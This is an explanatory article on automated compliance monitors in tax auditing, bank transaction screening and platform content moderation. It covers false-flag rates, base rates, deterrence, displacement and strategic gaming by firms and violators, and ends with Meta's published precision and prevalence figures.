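# AI systems as compliance monitors of human and corporate conduct

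## How an automated compliance monitor works

An automated compliance monitor is a computer system that scores conduct against a rule and marks some of it for action. The conduct may be a post on a social media platform, a payment through a bank, a trade on an exchange or a tax return. The mark, called a flag, means only that the item may break the rule. A person or another piece of software then has to act on it.

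Tax authorities and banks have long used monitors of this kind, and their reach is growing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists 126 active uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, in June 2025. Most were still in development, according to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but they include tools that pick out the returns most likely to break tax law. The change is faster on online platforms. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI handles half of the content review at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and that the company wants to raise this to 90% by the end of 2026. The target covers only certain content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of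 content moderation with AI* (2026).

Whether an automated compliance monitor does more good than harm depends on how often its flags are wrong, where violations shift when monitoring tightens, and who is responsible when a flag harms someone who broke no rule.

### From rule to appeal

The monitor is one step in a longer process. Somebody writes a rule, and an organisation gathers data on the conduct it covers. A model turns the data on each case into a score, and cases that score above a threshold get a flag. A reviewer may check the flag, a sanction may follow, and the person concerned may be able to appeal. Tax offices, banks and platforms all have most of these steps, but different parties carry them out, sometimes in a different order.

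The auditing of US tax returns is the most complete example of the chain. Lowe (1976) described it to a congressional subcommittee on behalf of GAO in *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*. The IRS first audited a random sample of returns in depth to work out which entries tend to go with errors. A computer then assigned a weight to each of those entries on every individual return, and the sum was the return's DIF score (for "discriminant function", the statistical method behind it). Returns above a national cutoff went into a pool. A district office could order, say, 500 medium-income returns and would receive the 500 with the highest scores in its district. An experienced employee there screened them by eye and dropped those with an innocent explanation, such as a very large deduction with the paperwork attached. An examiner contacted the taxpayer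 only after this screening, then went through the records and proposed a change in the tax. A taxpayer who disagreed could see the examiner's supervisor, then go to a district conference, an appellate conference and the courts.

GAO surveyed taxpayers in four districts and found that, among those whom the IRS had told to pay more, only about 6% had taken even the first step of asking to meet the supervisor. A quarter had never heard from the IRS that they could appeal.

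The basic steps of that process are still in place after fifty years. Under the current manual, the IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026), staff still take returns in descending order of DIF score, and an experienced examiner still decides which ones to audit. The examiner who selects a return is not allowed to audit it.

US banks screen payments through a process that customers never see. According to Government Executive's *Following the Money* (2000), banks have had to file suspicious activity reports, which are confidential reports to the authorities about possible crime, since April 1, 1996. Under the rules described in the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, for example, that the money is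 linked to crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. In the process the manual describes, software raises an alert, and an investigator then looks at the account, what the bank knows about the customer and public sources. An authorized person or committee decides whether to file. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, rather than when the software raises the alert, because an inheritance or the sale of a house can easily trigger an alert.

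From then on, the bank may not tell the customer that a report exists. The report itself carries no penalty, but the police may investigate, and the bank may close the account under its own standards. A customer who loses an account this way cannot contest the report, because the bank must keep it secret.

On Facebook, automated systems check posts against Meta's own Community Standards. According to *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), the company at first relied on users to report posts and on staff to remove them. Now a model reviews posts first. *How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022) describes one system that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate one that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Meta then trains the model on the reviewers' decisions. Users can appeal, and under the plans in *Transforming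 content enforcement with AI* (Meta, updated March 2026), people still make the final decision on appeals against the disabling of an account.

### Four ways to score a case

The first automated monitors applied fixed rules. *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, Hiniker's account from inside the agency, describes how IRS staff still chose returns by hand in 1960. They could not review every return, and they did not choose uniformly among those they reviewed. Programmers then turned the reviewers' criteria into software that screened every individual return, but it selected far more than the IRS could audit. Ranking returns by the number of criteria they met worked better, but it treated the criteria as independent and equally important, which they were not.

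A fixed rule needs only an expert who can state it, and anyone can see afterwards why it produced a flag. But anyone who knows the rule can also stay just under its threshold. The FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only cash above $10,000 in a day, which banks must report anyway. Customers who want to avoid that report deposit slightly less, so banks add filters for cash between $7,000 and $10,000, or for repeated deposits of $3,000 that reach $30,000 within 15 days. Expert systems combine hundreds or thousands of rules that feed into each other. *Technologies for Detecting Money Laundering*, a 1995 study for the US Congress, describes one at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). From March 1993 it scored the suspiciousness of about 200,000 transactions a week, and of the people and accounts behind them, so that analysts could choose whom to investigate.

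The second method is a classifier trained on past cases: a statistical model that learns from examples which features go with violations. The DIF formula, in full use from 1971, is an early one, and Hiniker explains how it works. The IRS split its randomly audited returns into those where the audit had led to a large change in tax and those where it had changed little or nothing. For each line of the return it then compared how often the two groups reported an amount in a given range. In his invented example, 20% of the first group and 8% of the second report between $201 and $225 on some line, so an amount in that range gets a ratio of 20/8, or 2.5. The score of a return is a weighted sum of such ratios,

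score = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₙrₙ,

where r is the ratio for a line and λ is a weight that allows for the overlap between lines. With a weight of 2, the amount in the example adds 5 points. Ten to fifteen lines were usually enough. To test the formula, the IRS let it compete with hand selection and with the programmed criteria on 13,000 returns from an earlier year, and audited every return that any of the methods chose. The formula found the most returns with a large change in tax.

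A classifier is trained on past cases with known outcomes, and any peculiarities in those cases carry over to it. The designers of the DIF formula left out taxpayers who had paid too much, because their returns had no distinctive profile. Hiniker reports that later tests showed no prejudice against these taxpayers, but Lowe found that they were less likely to be audited, partly because of a bias in the formulas, though mostly because human screeners could not recognise them. The IRS had random audits to learn from, while banks mostly have their own old investigations. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, a position paper by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, recommends trained models only where those investigations ended in clear results.

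Anomaly detection does not require known outcomes. The software looks for conduct that departs from the customer's own history or from that of similar customers, which makes it useful against schemes that nobody has seen before. It needs a lot of data on ordinary behaviour and a sensible choice of which customers to compare. For example, the FFIEC notes that a check-cashing shop normally withdraws cash. A shop that deposits large sums is unusual even if it has done so for years, and a system that compares the shop only with its own history will miss it. The larger limitation is that unusual conduct is mostly lawful, so a flag is little evidence of wrongdoing until somebody has looked into the case.

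The newest monitors use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to judge a case against a written rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure. The model receives an instruction, the policy, the post and some account details. It returns a verdict, a probability that the post breaks the policy, and its reasoning. When the policy changes, the operator can edit the policy text instead of collecting thousands of new examples. OpenAI has released a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, for checking content against a written policy.

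An LLM therefore needs a well-written policy, and even that may not be enough. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in wording can alter the verdict on an unchanged post. It proposes leaving the LLM out of the final step. The system instead finds similar posts that already have a decision and decides by a vote among their labels, so a change of policy means relabelling those precedents. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue more generally that a policy in a prompt cannot fully govern what a model does. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) offers a partial safeguard by asking the model to explain each verdict and quote the policy passages behind it. This gives a reviewer something to check, but the model supplies the passages after its verdict, so they may not be what produced it.

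Older methods are still used alongside newer ones. The Wolfsberg Group wants banks to combine rules, trained models and anomaly detection, and sees LLMs mainly as a way to summarise alerts for investigators.

### Ranking, deciding and the duty to monitor

The DIF score ranks tax returns without declaring anyone compliant or non-compliant. A ranking was enough because the IRS audited only 1 to 2% of individual returns in Hiniker's day. It needed the right returns at the top of the list, and the number of auditors determined how far down the list it went. A wrong flag in such a system puts the taxpayer through an audit, but nobody owes more tax because of the score alone.

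A monitor that decides cases imposes the sanction itself. Meta's *How technology detects violations* states that most removals happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post. A person then reviews the removal only if the user appeals. Meta also ranks the posts its technology cannot settle, queuing them for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules.

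*Predictors of Unreported Income* (Cyr, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2002) reports a test that compared a score for unreported income with the judgment of eleven experienced IRS agents. The agents all reviewed the same 400 returns, without knowing that half came from the top 2% of scores and half from the bottom 50%. A majority of the agents picked 141 of the 200 high-scoring returns as suspicious and 41 of the 200 low-scoring ones. In a second round, when they had the original returns and more data, the figures were 122 and 40. The individual choices changed more than the totals, and only 54% of the selections that agents made in at least one round appeared in both. Because the test used the agents' majority view as its standard, it measured how well the agents and the score agreed and could not show which was right.

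Automated tools are also beginning to make some screening decisions instead of only ranking cases. Under the IRS manual, an automated tool should now replace the employee who screens returns "when appropriate", although an examiner still carries out the audit.

It also matters on whose behalf the monitor runs. A tax authority enforces the state's law with the state's powers. A bank is a private firm that the law requires to watch its own customers. Federal law protects it from civil liability for the reports it files, while the Treasury had by 1995 imposed millions of dollars in penalties, mostly on banks that failed to block forbidden transfers. A bank in doubt therefore has good reason to report, and the Wolfsberg Group concedes that some past filings were "defensive in nature". The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is the job of the police. Platforms fall somewhere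 in between, since they mostly enforce their own rules but also have some legal duties.

### How to count the errors

Suppose that a monitor scores 1,000 payments and that 50 of them really break the rule. These numbers are invented.

| | Breaks the rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that break the rule (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (40 of 100, or 40%). The false positive rate is the share of compliant cases that the monitor flags (60 of 950, or about 6%).

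People often confuse the last two measures. The 60 wrongly flagged payments are 6% of the innocent cases but 60% of the flags, so a monitor with a false positive rate that sounds low can still be wrong in most of its flags. The gap between the two percentages widens as violations become rarer. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this monitor gets 93% of cases right, while one that never flagged anything would get 95%.

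Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for another. If the operator lowers it, the monitor might catch 45 of the 50 violations but flag 150 innocent payments, which raises recall to 90% and lowers precision to 23%. Meta describes the same dilemma, saying that technology that is too aggressive will remove millions of harmless posts, while technology that is too cautious will miss a banned image because somebody took a screenshot of it. The right setting depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to trouble an innocent person, and the two errors usually harm different people.

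The table also assumes that the operator knows the ground truth, the best available finding on whether a violation occurred, for all 1,000 cases. Operators seldom do, because they mostly investigate the cases they flag. They can fill in the top row but have to guess at the row below it. This problem, known as selective labels, makes recall much harder to estimate than precision, which is fairly easy. Banks get a partial view of the unflagged cases when they lower the threshold as a test and investigate cases just below the old one. The IRS's random audits give a fuller view because they include returns that no score would have selected.

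## Theory: why flags are often wrong and how violators adapt

In the invented table of 1,000 payments, one payment in twenty broke the rule and most of the flags were wrong. Serious violations are usually much rarer, which lowers precision further. People who break rules also change their behavior when they know they are being monitored, so a monitor that does well on past cases may do less well once violators know about it.

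### Rare violations

Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Of all the cases that a monitor scores, a share br are violations that it flags, and a share (1 − b)f are innocent cases that it flags. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

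Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1 in 1,000 is illicit, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 9,000 of the 10,000 illicit payments and 99,900 of the 9,990,000 innocent ones. Its precision is 9,000 out of 108,900, or about 8%, which means about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

Even if the monitor caught every illicit payment, its precision would be only 9%, because innocent payments are so numerous that precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. To reach 91% precision at its current recall, the monitor could produce only about 900 false flags. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 innocent payments to about 1 in 11,100.

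Even at 8% precision, a flag raises the probability that a payment is illicit about eightyfold, from one in a thousand to one in twelve. If a second reviewer has the same error rates as the monitor but makes unrelated errors, the reviewer would confirm 8,100 of the correct flags and only 999 of the wrong ones. This would raise precision to 89% but lower recall to 81%. A reviewer who looks at the same data as the monitor will probably repeat some of its mistakes, so precision will improve less.

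Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the formula to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from two intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms long before they became that unreliable. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, but research on power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. Intruders can take advantage of this. Axelsson cites old security lore that the best time to try to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when the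 staff are used to false ones.

A monitor's precision depends on the base rate, so an operator cannot assume that it will carry over from one group of people to another. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie-detector tests, illustrates this with two hypothetical groups of 10,000 people who take the same test. In a group of criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the threshold. In a group of security agency employees that includes ten spies, only 0.5% to 5% of those who fail are spies. Both results assume a more accurate test than the polygraph is likely to be in practice. Similarly, a tool that works well on accounts the police already suspect may work badly when applied to all accounts.

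The review also notes that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening program and that one can at best put rough bounds on it. The rate of 1 in 1,000 in the payments example is an assumption. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the same monitor would have a precision of 48%.

### Where to set the threshold

An operator who finds 99,900 false flags intolerable can raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more violations. How many more depends on how the scores overlap. Suppose that the scores of innocent payments and those of illicit payments each follow a bell curve of the same width, a simplification that the National Research Council also uses. The bank would then face choices like these:

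| False positive rate | Illicit payments caught | Illicit payments missed | Innocent payments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,750 | 250 | 499,500 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 6,980 | 3,020 | 9,990 | 41% |
| 0.009% | 4,450 | 5,550 | 900 | 83% |

Raising the threshold alone therefore cannot give the bank 91% precision at 90% recall. At a threshold that produces only 900 false flags, this monitor misses more than half of the illicit payments. The bank needs a monitor that better distinguishes illicit payments from legitimate ones, perhaps by using more data on each payment.

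Suppose a missed violation does harm M and a false flag does harm F. Flagging a case then reduces the expected harm whenever the probability that it is a violation exceeds F/(F + M). If a missed violation is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the operator should flag every case with a probability above about 2%. So low precision can be reasonable if a flag only leads to a few minutes of review, but it is much harder to defend if a flag freezes somebody's account. The harm to the operator may also differ from the harm to everyone else, as it does for a bank that fears a fine for a missed report.

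The National Research Council considered a test with a "suspicious" threshold, meant to catch most spies. If 20 of 10,000 employees were serious security violators, a test that caught 16 of them would also accuse about 1,600 employees who were not. Several US agencies seemed to have chosen a "friendly" threshold instead, one that few employees fail, although the Council had only anecdotal evidence for this. Such a test misses most spies, but it may still discourage some people from becoming spies, as long as they do not know how hard it is to fail.

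### Deterrence

The usual starting point for the theory of deterrence is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that dates from 1968. Becker treats an offence as a choice like any other: people commit one if they expect to be better off than they would be otherwise. In the simplest version, they comply when

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the violation.

With a penalty of 100 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty for a violation is 10, so someone commits one only if they would gain more than 10 from it.

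Multiplying the chance of detection by the penalty assumes that people care only about the average outcome. If they did, doubling either one would deter them equally. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the penalty, which in his framework means that offenders like risk. If that is also true of people who evade taxes or launder money, it is an argument for monitors, which raise the chance of detection without changing the penalty.

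False flags can weaken deterrence too. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, explain that a person compares the expected penalty for breaking the rule with the expected penalty for keeping it. The more often the authorities punish innocent people, the less anyone loses by breaking the rule. Applied to a monitor whose every flag led to a penalty, their argument means that the deterrent would be

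(recall − false positive rate) × penalty.

In the payments example this is 89% of the penalty, compared with 90% if there were no false flags. So eleven of every twelve flags can be false and the monitor will still deter almost as well as one that never flags an innocent person. Almost all the harm from false flags falls on the people who are wrongly flagged.

Low precision does weaken deterrence when somebody has to investigate each flag before a penalty can follow, because false flags use up the investigators' time. If they have time for 5,000 of the 108,900 flags and pick them at random, an illicit payment has about a 4% chance of being investigated. With a penalty of 100, anyone who stands to gain more than about 4 from the payment would make it.

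Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies to mistakes about what a person did. A customer who shares a name with a criminal runs the same risk of a wrongful flag whether or not he breaks the rule, so this kind of mistake harms him without directly changing his incentives. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that people who fear a wrongful penalty may give up useful activities or take excessive precautions. A charity might stop sending money to a country because payments there often trigger flags, and a count of false flags would not include that loss.

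### Two channels

Becker's condition compares a violation with obeying the law, but most people who are willing to break a rule can do so in more than one way. In a footnote, Becker allows for this: the number of offences of one kind depends partly on the chances of conviction and the punishments for competing offences. This gives a simple model of displacement, the movement of violations to a form, place or time that is less closely monitored. The violator compares

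gain − probability of detection × penalty

for every channel, picks the highest, and complies only if all of them are negative.

Suppose a violator can use either of two channels, A or B, each with a 10% chance of detection and a penalty of 100 if caught. A violation gains him 30 in A and 25 in B, so on average he nets 20 in A and 15 in B, and he chooses A. Now a new monitor raises detection in A to 50%. A violation there would lose him 20 on average, so he moves to B and nets 15. The monitor has reduced his average gain by 5 but has not reduced the number of violations.

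Flags on channel A now fall, investigators find nothing there, and the operator of the monitor may well report a success. The record would look the same if the violator had given up, so the operator cannot tell displacement from deterrence using A's data alone. That requires data from channel B, where monitoring is weaker.

The outcome depends on how good the violator's second choice is. If channel B offered a gain of only 8, it would not be worth the expected penalty of 10, and the same monitor would end the violations altogether. When violators' second choices vary, tighter monitoring in A will deter some and shift others to another channel, and the theory does not determine the proportions.

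In this example, the violator would have no profitable option if detection were just above 30% in A and just above 25% in B. Reaching those levels would take about 35 additional percentage points of detection in total, fewer than the 40 that the new monitor added in A. If a percentage point takes the same effort in both channels, stopping the violations would have taken less effort than the new monitor took to move them to B.

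Displacement is worst when the second channel does more harm than the first. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the related idea of marginal deterrence, giving people who will offend anyway a reason to choose the less harmful offence. The authorities can do this by making penalties rise with the harm or by putting more effort into detecting the worse offence. An AI monitor that greatly improves detection of a minor violation, because the data on it are good, can instead give violators a reason to choose a more harmful one.

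### Gaming the score

A violator can also stay in the same channel and change what the monitor measures. The field that studies this is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from schools. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do, so an admissions office could use it to choose students. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. This raises the number without changing the child's ability, so the number stops being a useful predictor.

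"Strategic Classification" models a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. He does so only if the change gets him accepted and costs less than acceptance is worth to him. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so it has to choose a rule that works after people have responded to it.

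The same logic applies to a monitor. Suppose it flags every firm with a suspicion score of 70 or more. Avoiding a flag is worth 100 to a firm, and a firm can lower its score at a cost of 10 per point without changing its actual conduct. A violator with a score of 76 spends about 60 to get below the threshold and gains about 40 overall. One with a score of 85 would have to spend more than 150, so it does not try. The monitor therefore misses the violators whose original scores were between 70 and 80.

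A regulator who foresees this can lower the threshold to 60. A violator whose honest score is 70 or more would then have to lower it by more than ten points, which costs more than 100, so the monitor catches them all again. Hardt and colleagues similarly shift the boundary by the distance that people would be willing to move to cross it. They can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends in a simple way on where a person starts and ends. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even a good approximation is computationally intractable.

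They tested the method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. When simulated spammers adjusted their messages, the new rule beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming and the method had the spammers' costs partly wrong. The researchers made up the cost function that determined how the spammers responded, and they call its values "rather arbitrary". The method can therefore work despite errors in its assumptions, but the test doesn't measure how much real spammers would adapt.

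Under the lower threshold, an innocent firm with an honest score of 65, which was safe before, has to spend 50 to avoid a flag. If 1,000 innocent firms have scores spread evenly between 60 and 70, they will spend about 50,000 in total. The monitor's false positive rate does not reflect this spending, because the firms that pay are not flagged.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove that the problem is general. They define the social burden of a rule as the average effort or expense that deserving people would need to get the right result. Under broad assumptions about that effort and expense, any threshold that is more accurate than the one the institution would choose if nobody gamed the rule also increases the social burden. The threshold that is most accurate against gaming is the worst for deserving people of any an institution would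 sensibly consider. They recommend a threshold between these two, and in some cases a gradual tightening, because people take time to learn how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, exchanged tips in private chat groups about how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

The burden can also fall unequally. Milli and colleagues consider two reasons: innocent members of one group may start with less favourable scores, or may have to pay more to change them. In both cases a stricter threshold widens the gap in burden between the groups or leaves it unchanged. In the example above, an innocent firm with a score of 64 pays about 40 to get below 60. A firm without a compliance department might pay twice as much per point, or about 80 in total.

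They illustrate this with 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming puts a larger additional burden on creditworthy black borrowers. The scores are real, but they assume how hard it is to raise a score by one point, so the data support the direction of the effect but do not measure its size.

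All of this assumes that the institution can only change the rule, but in practice it can also check what people tell it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the model, which brings it close to the two-channel example. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6, fake an income at 0.3 or fake a statement of assets at 0.2. The penalty for getting caught is 2. If the lender audits 5% of claims, the expected penalty adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, and faking assets is still the cheapest option at 0.3. If it audits 40%, the fakes cost 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. If it audits 40% of asset claims but leaves the rate for income claims at 5%, the applicant fakes income, at a cost of 0.4.

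Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that an institution should audit only as much as it needs to deter gaming, even if it can afford more, because audits sometimes accuse honest people and extra audits only add false accusations. They also find a conflict of interest: a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with milder ones. This finding qualifies an older result of Becker's, which Polinsky and Shavell also set out, that the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to combine the largest possible fine with a low chance of detection. Such a fine is very hard on anyone the enforcer wrongly accuses.

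### Secret rules and random checks

Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust defence against gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Secrecy can also lead the operator to make more mistakes than if it had published the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses an operator that hides its rule and designs it on the assumption that people will guess it fairly accurately. Small errors in their guesses can make the design fail completely.

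Secrecy is also unfair if some people can find out more than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier research in which people learn about a hidden rule only from results they can see, such as those of people similar to themselves. Groups that see different results end up with unequal outcomes. A large bank that employs former regulators is better placed to guess a secret threshold than a small business.

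Randomness is more promising, because knowing the rule does not help much if chance also affects the result. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a case in which random noise in the measured features removes the incentive for two equally qualified groups to game the classifier. The institution using the classifier then classifies people as accurately as those features allow and treats the groups alike.

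In the threshold example, suppose the threshold is 70 again and the monitor adds a random amount to each score, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Lowering its underlying score by one point now costs a firm 10 but improves its chance of avoiding a flag by at most 8 percentage points, which is worth 8, so no firm games the score. A violator with a score of 75, who would previously have avoided a flag, now gets one 84% of the time. But an innocent firm with a score of 65 gets one 16% of the time, and two innocent firms with identical scores can receive different results by luck. Whether that is fairer than making both of them pay 50 to get below a stricter threshold is a question of values.

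An operator can also choose at random whom to check, regardless of score, so that a violator who has gamed the score still runs some risk. Applying the same random check to every channel gives nobody a reason to switch channels, since it adds the same expected penalty everywhere. But at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, nearly all the people selected will be innocent, and unlike people with high scores, they have done nothing to attract attention. In return, random selection does not single out groups whose innocent members tend to have high scores, and it produces evidence about cases the monitor does not flag.

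Timing matters as much as selection. The National Research Council judged that lie-detector tests at known intervals were probably less effective than irregular ones. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates companies that have to report on themselves under rules such as the EU's AI Act. In a typical set-up, a company reports a figure in each of twelve rounds and an auditor checks four of them. A company that knows the audit dates can tell the truth in those four rounds and exaggerate by five percentage points in the others, and the auditor will find no discrepancy. Drawing the dates at random makes no difference if the auditor then announces them. Auditing more often after a suspicious result does not help either, because the scheduled audits never produce one. If the auditor keeps the dates private, however,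 the company no longer escapes detection every time.

Even when the dates are secret, a company can hide an exaggeration by basing its report on a small sample, which has a wider margin of error. For a reported figure of about 40%, the margin is 3 points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 points with 100. An auditor who allows for sampling error will therefore notice a five-point exaggeration in the larger sample but miss it in the smaller one. Burnat and Davidson suggest flagging any report with too few cases. Their simulated companies follow scripts and have no profits to maximise, so the results show weaknesses in audit rules but not how often real companies exploit them.

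### A simulation of firms that learn the rule

Some governments are interested in publishing regulations as computer code, so that firms can test automatically whether they comply. This would reduce accidental violations, but it would also make it easier for firms to work out exactly how far they can go without breaking a rule. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) examines this by simulating 80 firms over 240 periods, with 30 runs for each type of regulation.

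Each firm chooses among seven strategies, which range from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable, and they copy successful competitors. The strategies closer to the edge are generally cheaper for the firm and do more harm to consumers. The simulation counts how many firms end up just inside the legal limit, how many break it, and how much harm consumers suffer on an artificial scale:

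| Type of regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Firms over the limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rules, never updated | 36.7% | 22.3% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rules, never updated | 41.1% | 27.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rules, updated in response to harm or clustering | 40.9% | 22.4% | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rules with anti-gaming measures | 38.0% | 21.1% | 0.177 |

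Machine-readable rules led more firms to operate just inside the limit and increased harm. In the regulator's enforcement data, the share of firms in that position rose by about 12 percentage points, from 28.1% to 40.3%, but the true share rose by only about 4 points. The rest of the apparent increase came from more precise measurement. Updating the rules reduced harm a little but had no reliable effect on this clustering, because many firms moved to just inside the new limit.

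The anti-gaming measures combined random variation in audits with an outcome check, which triggered a review when a firm seemed to be doing harm despite meeting the formal rule. The expected number of audits stayed the same. Most of the benefit came from the outcome check. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both measures, 0.179 without the random variation and 0.197 without the outcome check. More audits alone left it at 0.196. So in this model, checking directly for harm is more useful than making audits less predictable, but it only works if the regulator can observe the harm. Even with both measures, machine-readable rules led to no less harm than vague rules that nobody updated.

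These results depend heavily on the assumptions, including invented costs and harms for the seven strategies. In the model, making a rule machine-readable gives the regulator a more precise signal, but it also lets firms adjust faster, makes them copy each other more and changes how much harm loopholes do. When only the signal became more precise, 37.6% of firms ended up just inside the limit, compared with 41.3% in matching runs with the full set of changes. Most of the clustering therefore comes from assumptions about how firms react, which is what one would want to find out. The result also depends on how "just inside" is defined. With a band nearly twice as wide, the difference between machine-readable and vague rules shrinks to about 1 percentage point, and the anti-gaming measures no longer reduce clustering.

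He describes the simulation as a test of whether a mechanism is possible, not an estimate of what real firms do. The simpler models likewise can show that false flags may outnumber correct ones, that violations may move to other channels and that a stricter threshold may burden innocent people. But the size of each effect depends on facts the models don't supply, such as the real base rate, the profit in a violator's second-best channel and the cost of changing a score by one point.

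## Platform records: how often automated moderation errs

The models in the previous section do not specify how many of a monitor's flags are wrong or how many violations it misses. Meta now publishes an estimate of how many flags are wrong on Facebook and Instagram, and a partial substitute for the number of violations missed.

### Counting wrong removals

Meta first disclosed the worldwide precision of its enforcement for the third quarter of 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reported that wrong removals made up less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted that quarter, which approximates a false positive rate.

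Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples removed items and has people label each one as violating or not. When two people label the same item, a third settles any disagreement. The sample covers most but not all enforcement, and it includes removals by human reviewers, so the result is not purely an error rate for AI. The ground truth is Meta's own reading of its rules. If the labellers and the model make the same mistake about a dialect, a wrong removal will count as correct.

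To estimate the number of wrong removals, Meta calculates precision (the share of removals that were correct) for each policy, multiplies the error rate by the number of removals under that policy and adds up the results. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that it does this because volumes differ widely between policies. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of items a quarter as spam, but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. A single precision figure for all removals would therefore depend mostly on spam and could hide much lower precision under smaller policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook removes 200 million spam posts with a precision of 95% and 8 million threats with a precision of 60%. Overall precision is then about 94%, even though two in five of the removals for threats are wrong.

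Meta wrongly removed an estimated 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article on the conservative news site The Post Millennial. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If removals had continued at the rate the 2025 figures imply, roughly 365 million a quarter on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram, Meta would still have wrongly removed about 43 million items a quarter.

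Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which mostly covers late 2025 despite its title, mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" of the fourth quarter. Meta did not say how long this lasted. Assuming the previous quarter's pace of wrong removals, a week-long bug would have caused about 4 million extra ones but raised the quarterly total by only about 8%.

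### Violations that stay online

Precision does not measure missed violations, because the calculation uses only posts that Meta removed. A platform that correctly removed ten posts but left a million violating ones online would have a precision of 100%.

Meta therefore also estimates prevalence, the percentage of views on Facebook and Instagram that go to violating content. The introduction to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls prevalence the company's most important metric. Reviewers label a sample of the content people saw. As in the IRS's random audits, the sample does not depend on flags. In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook, or about one view in 500.

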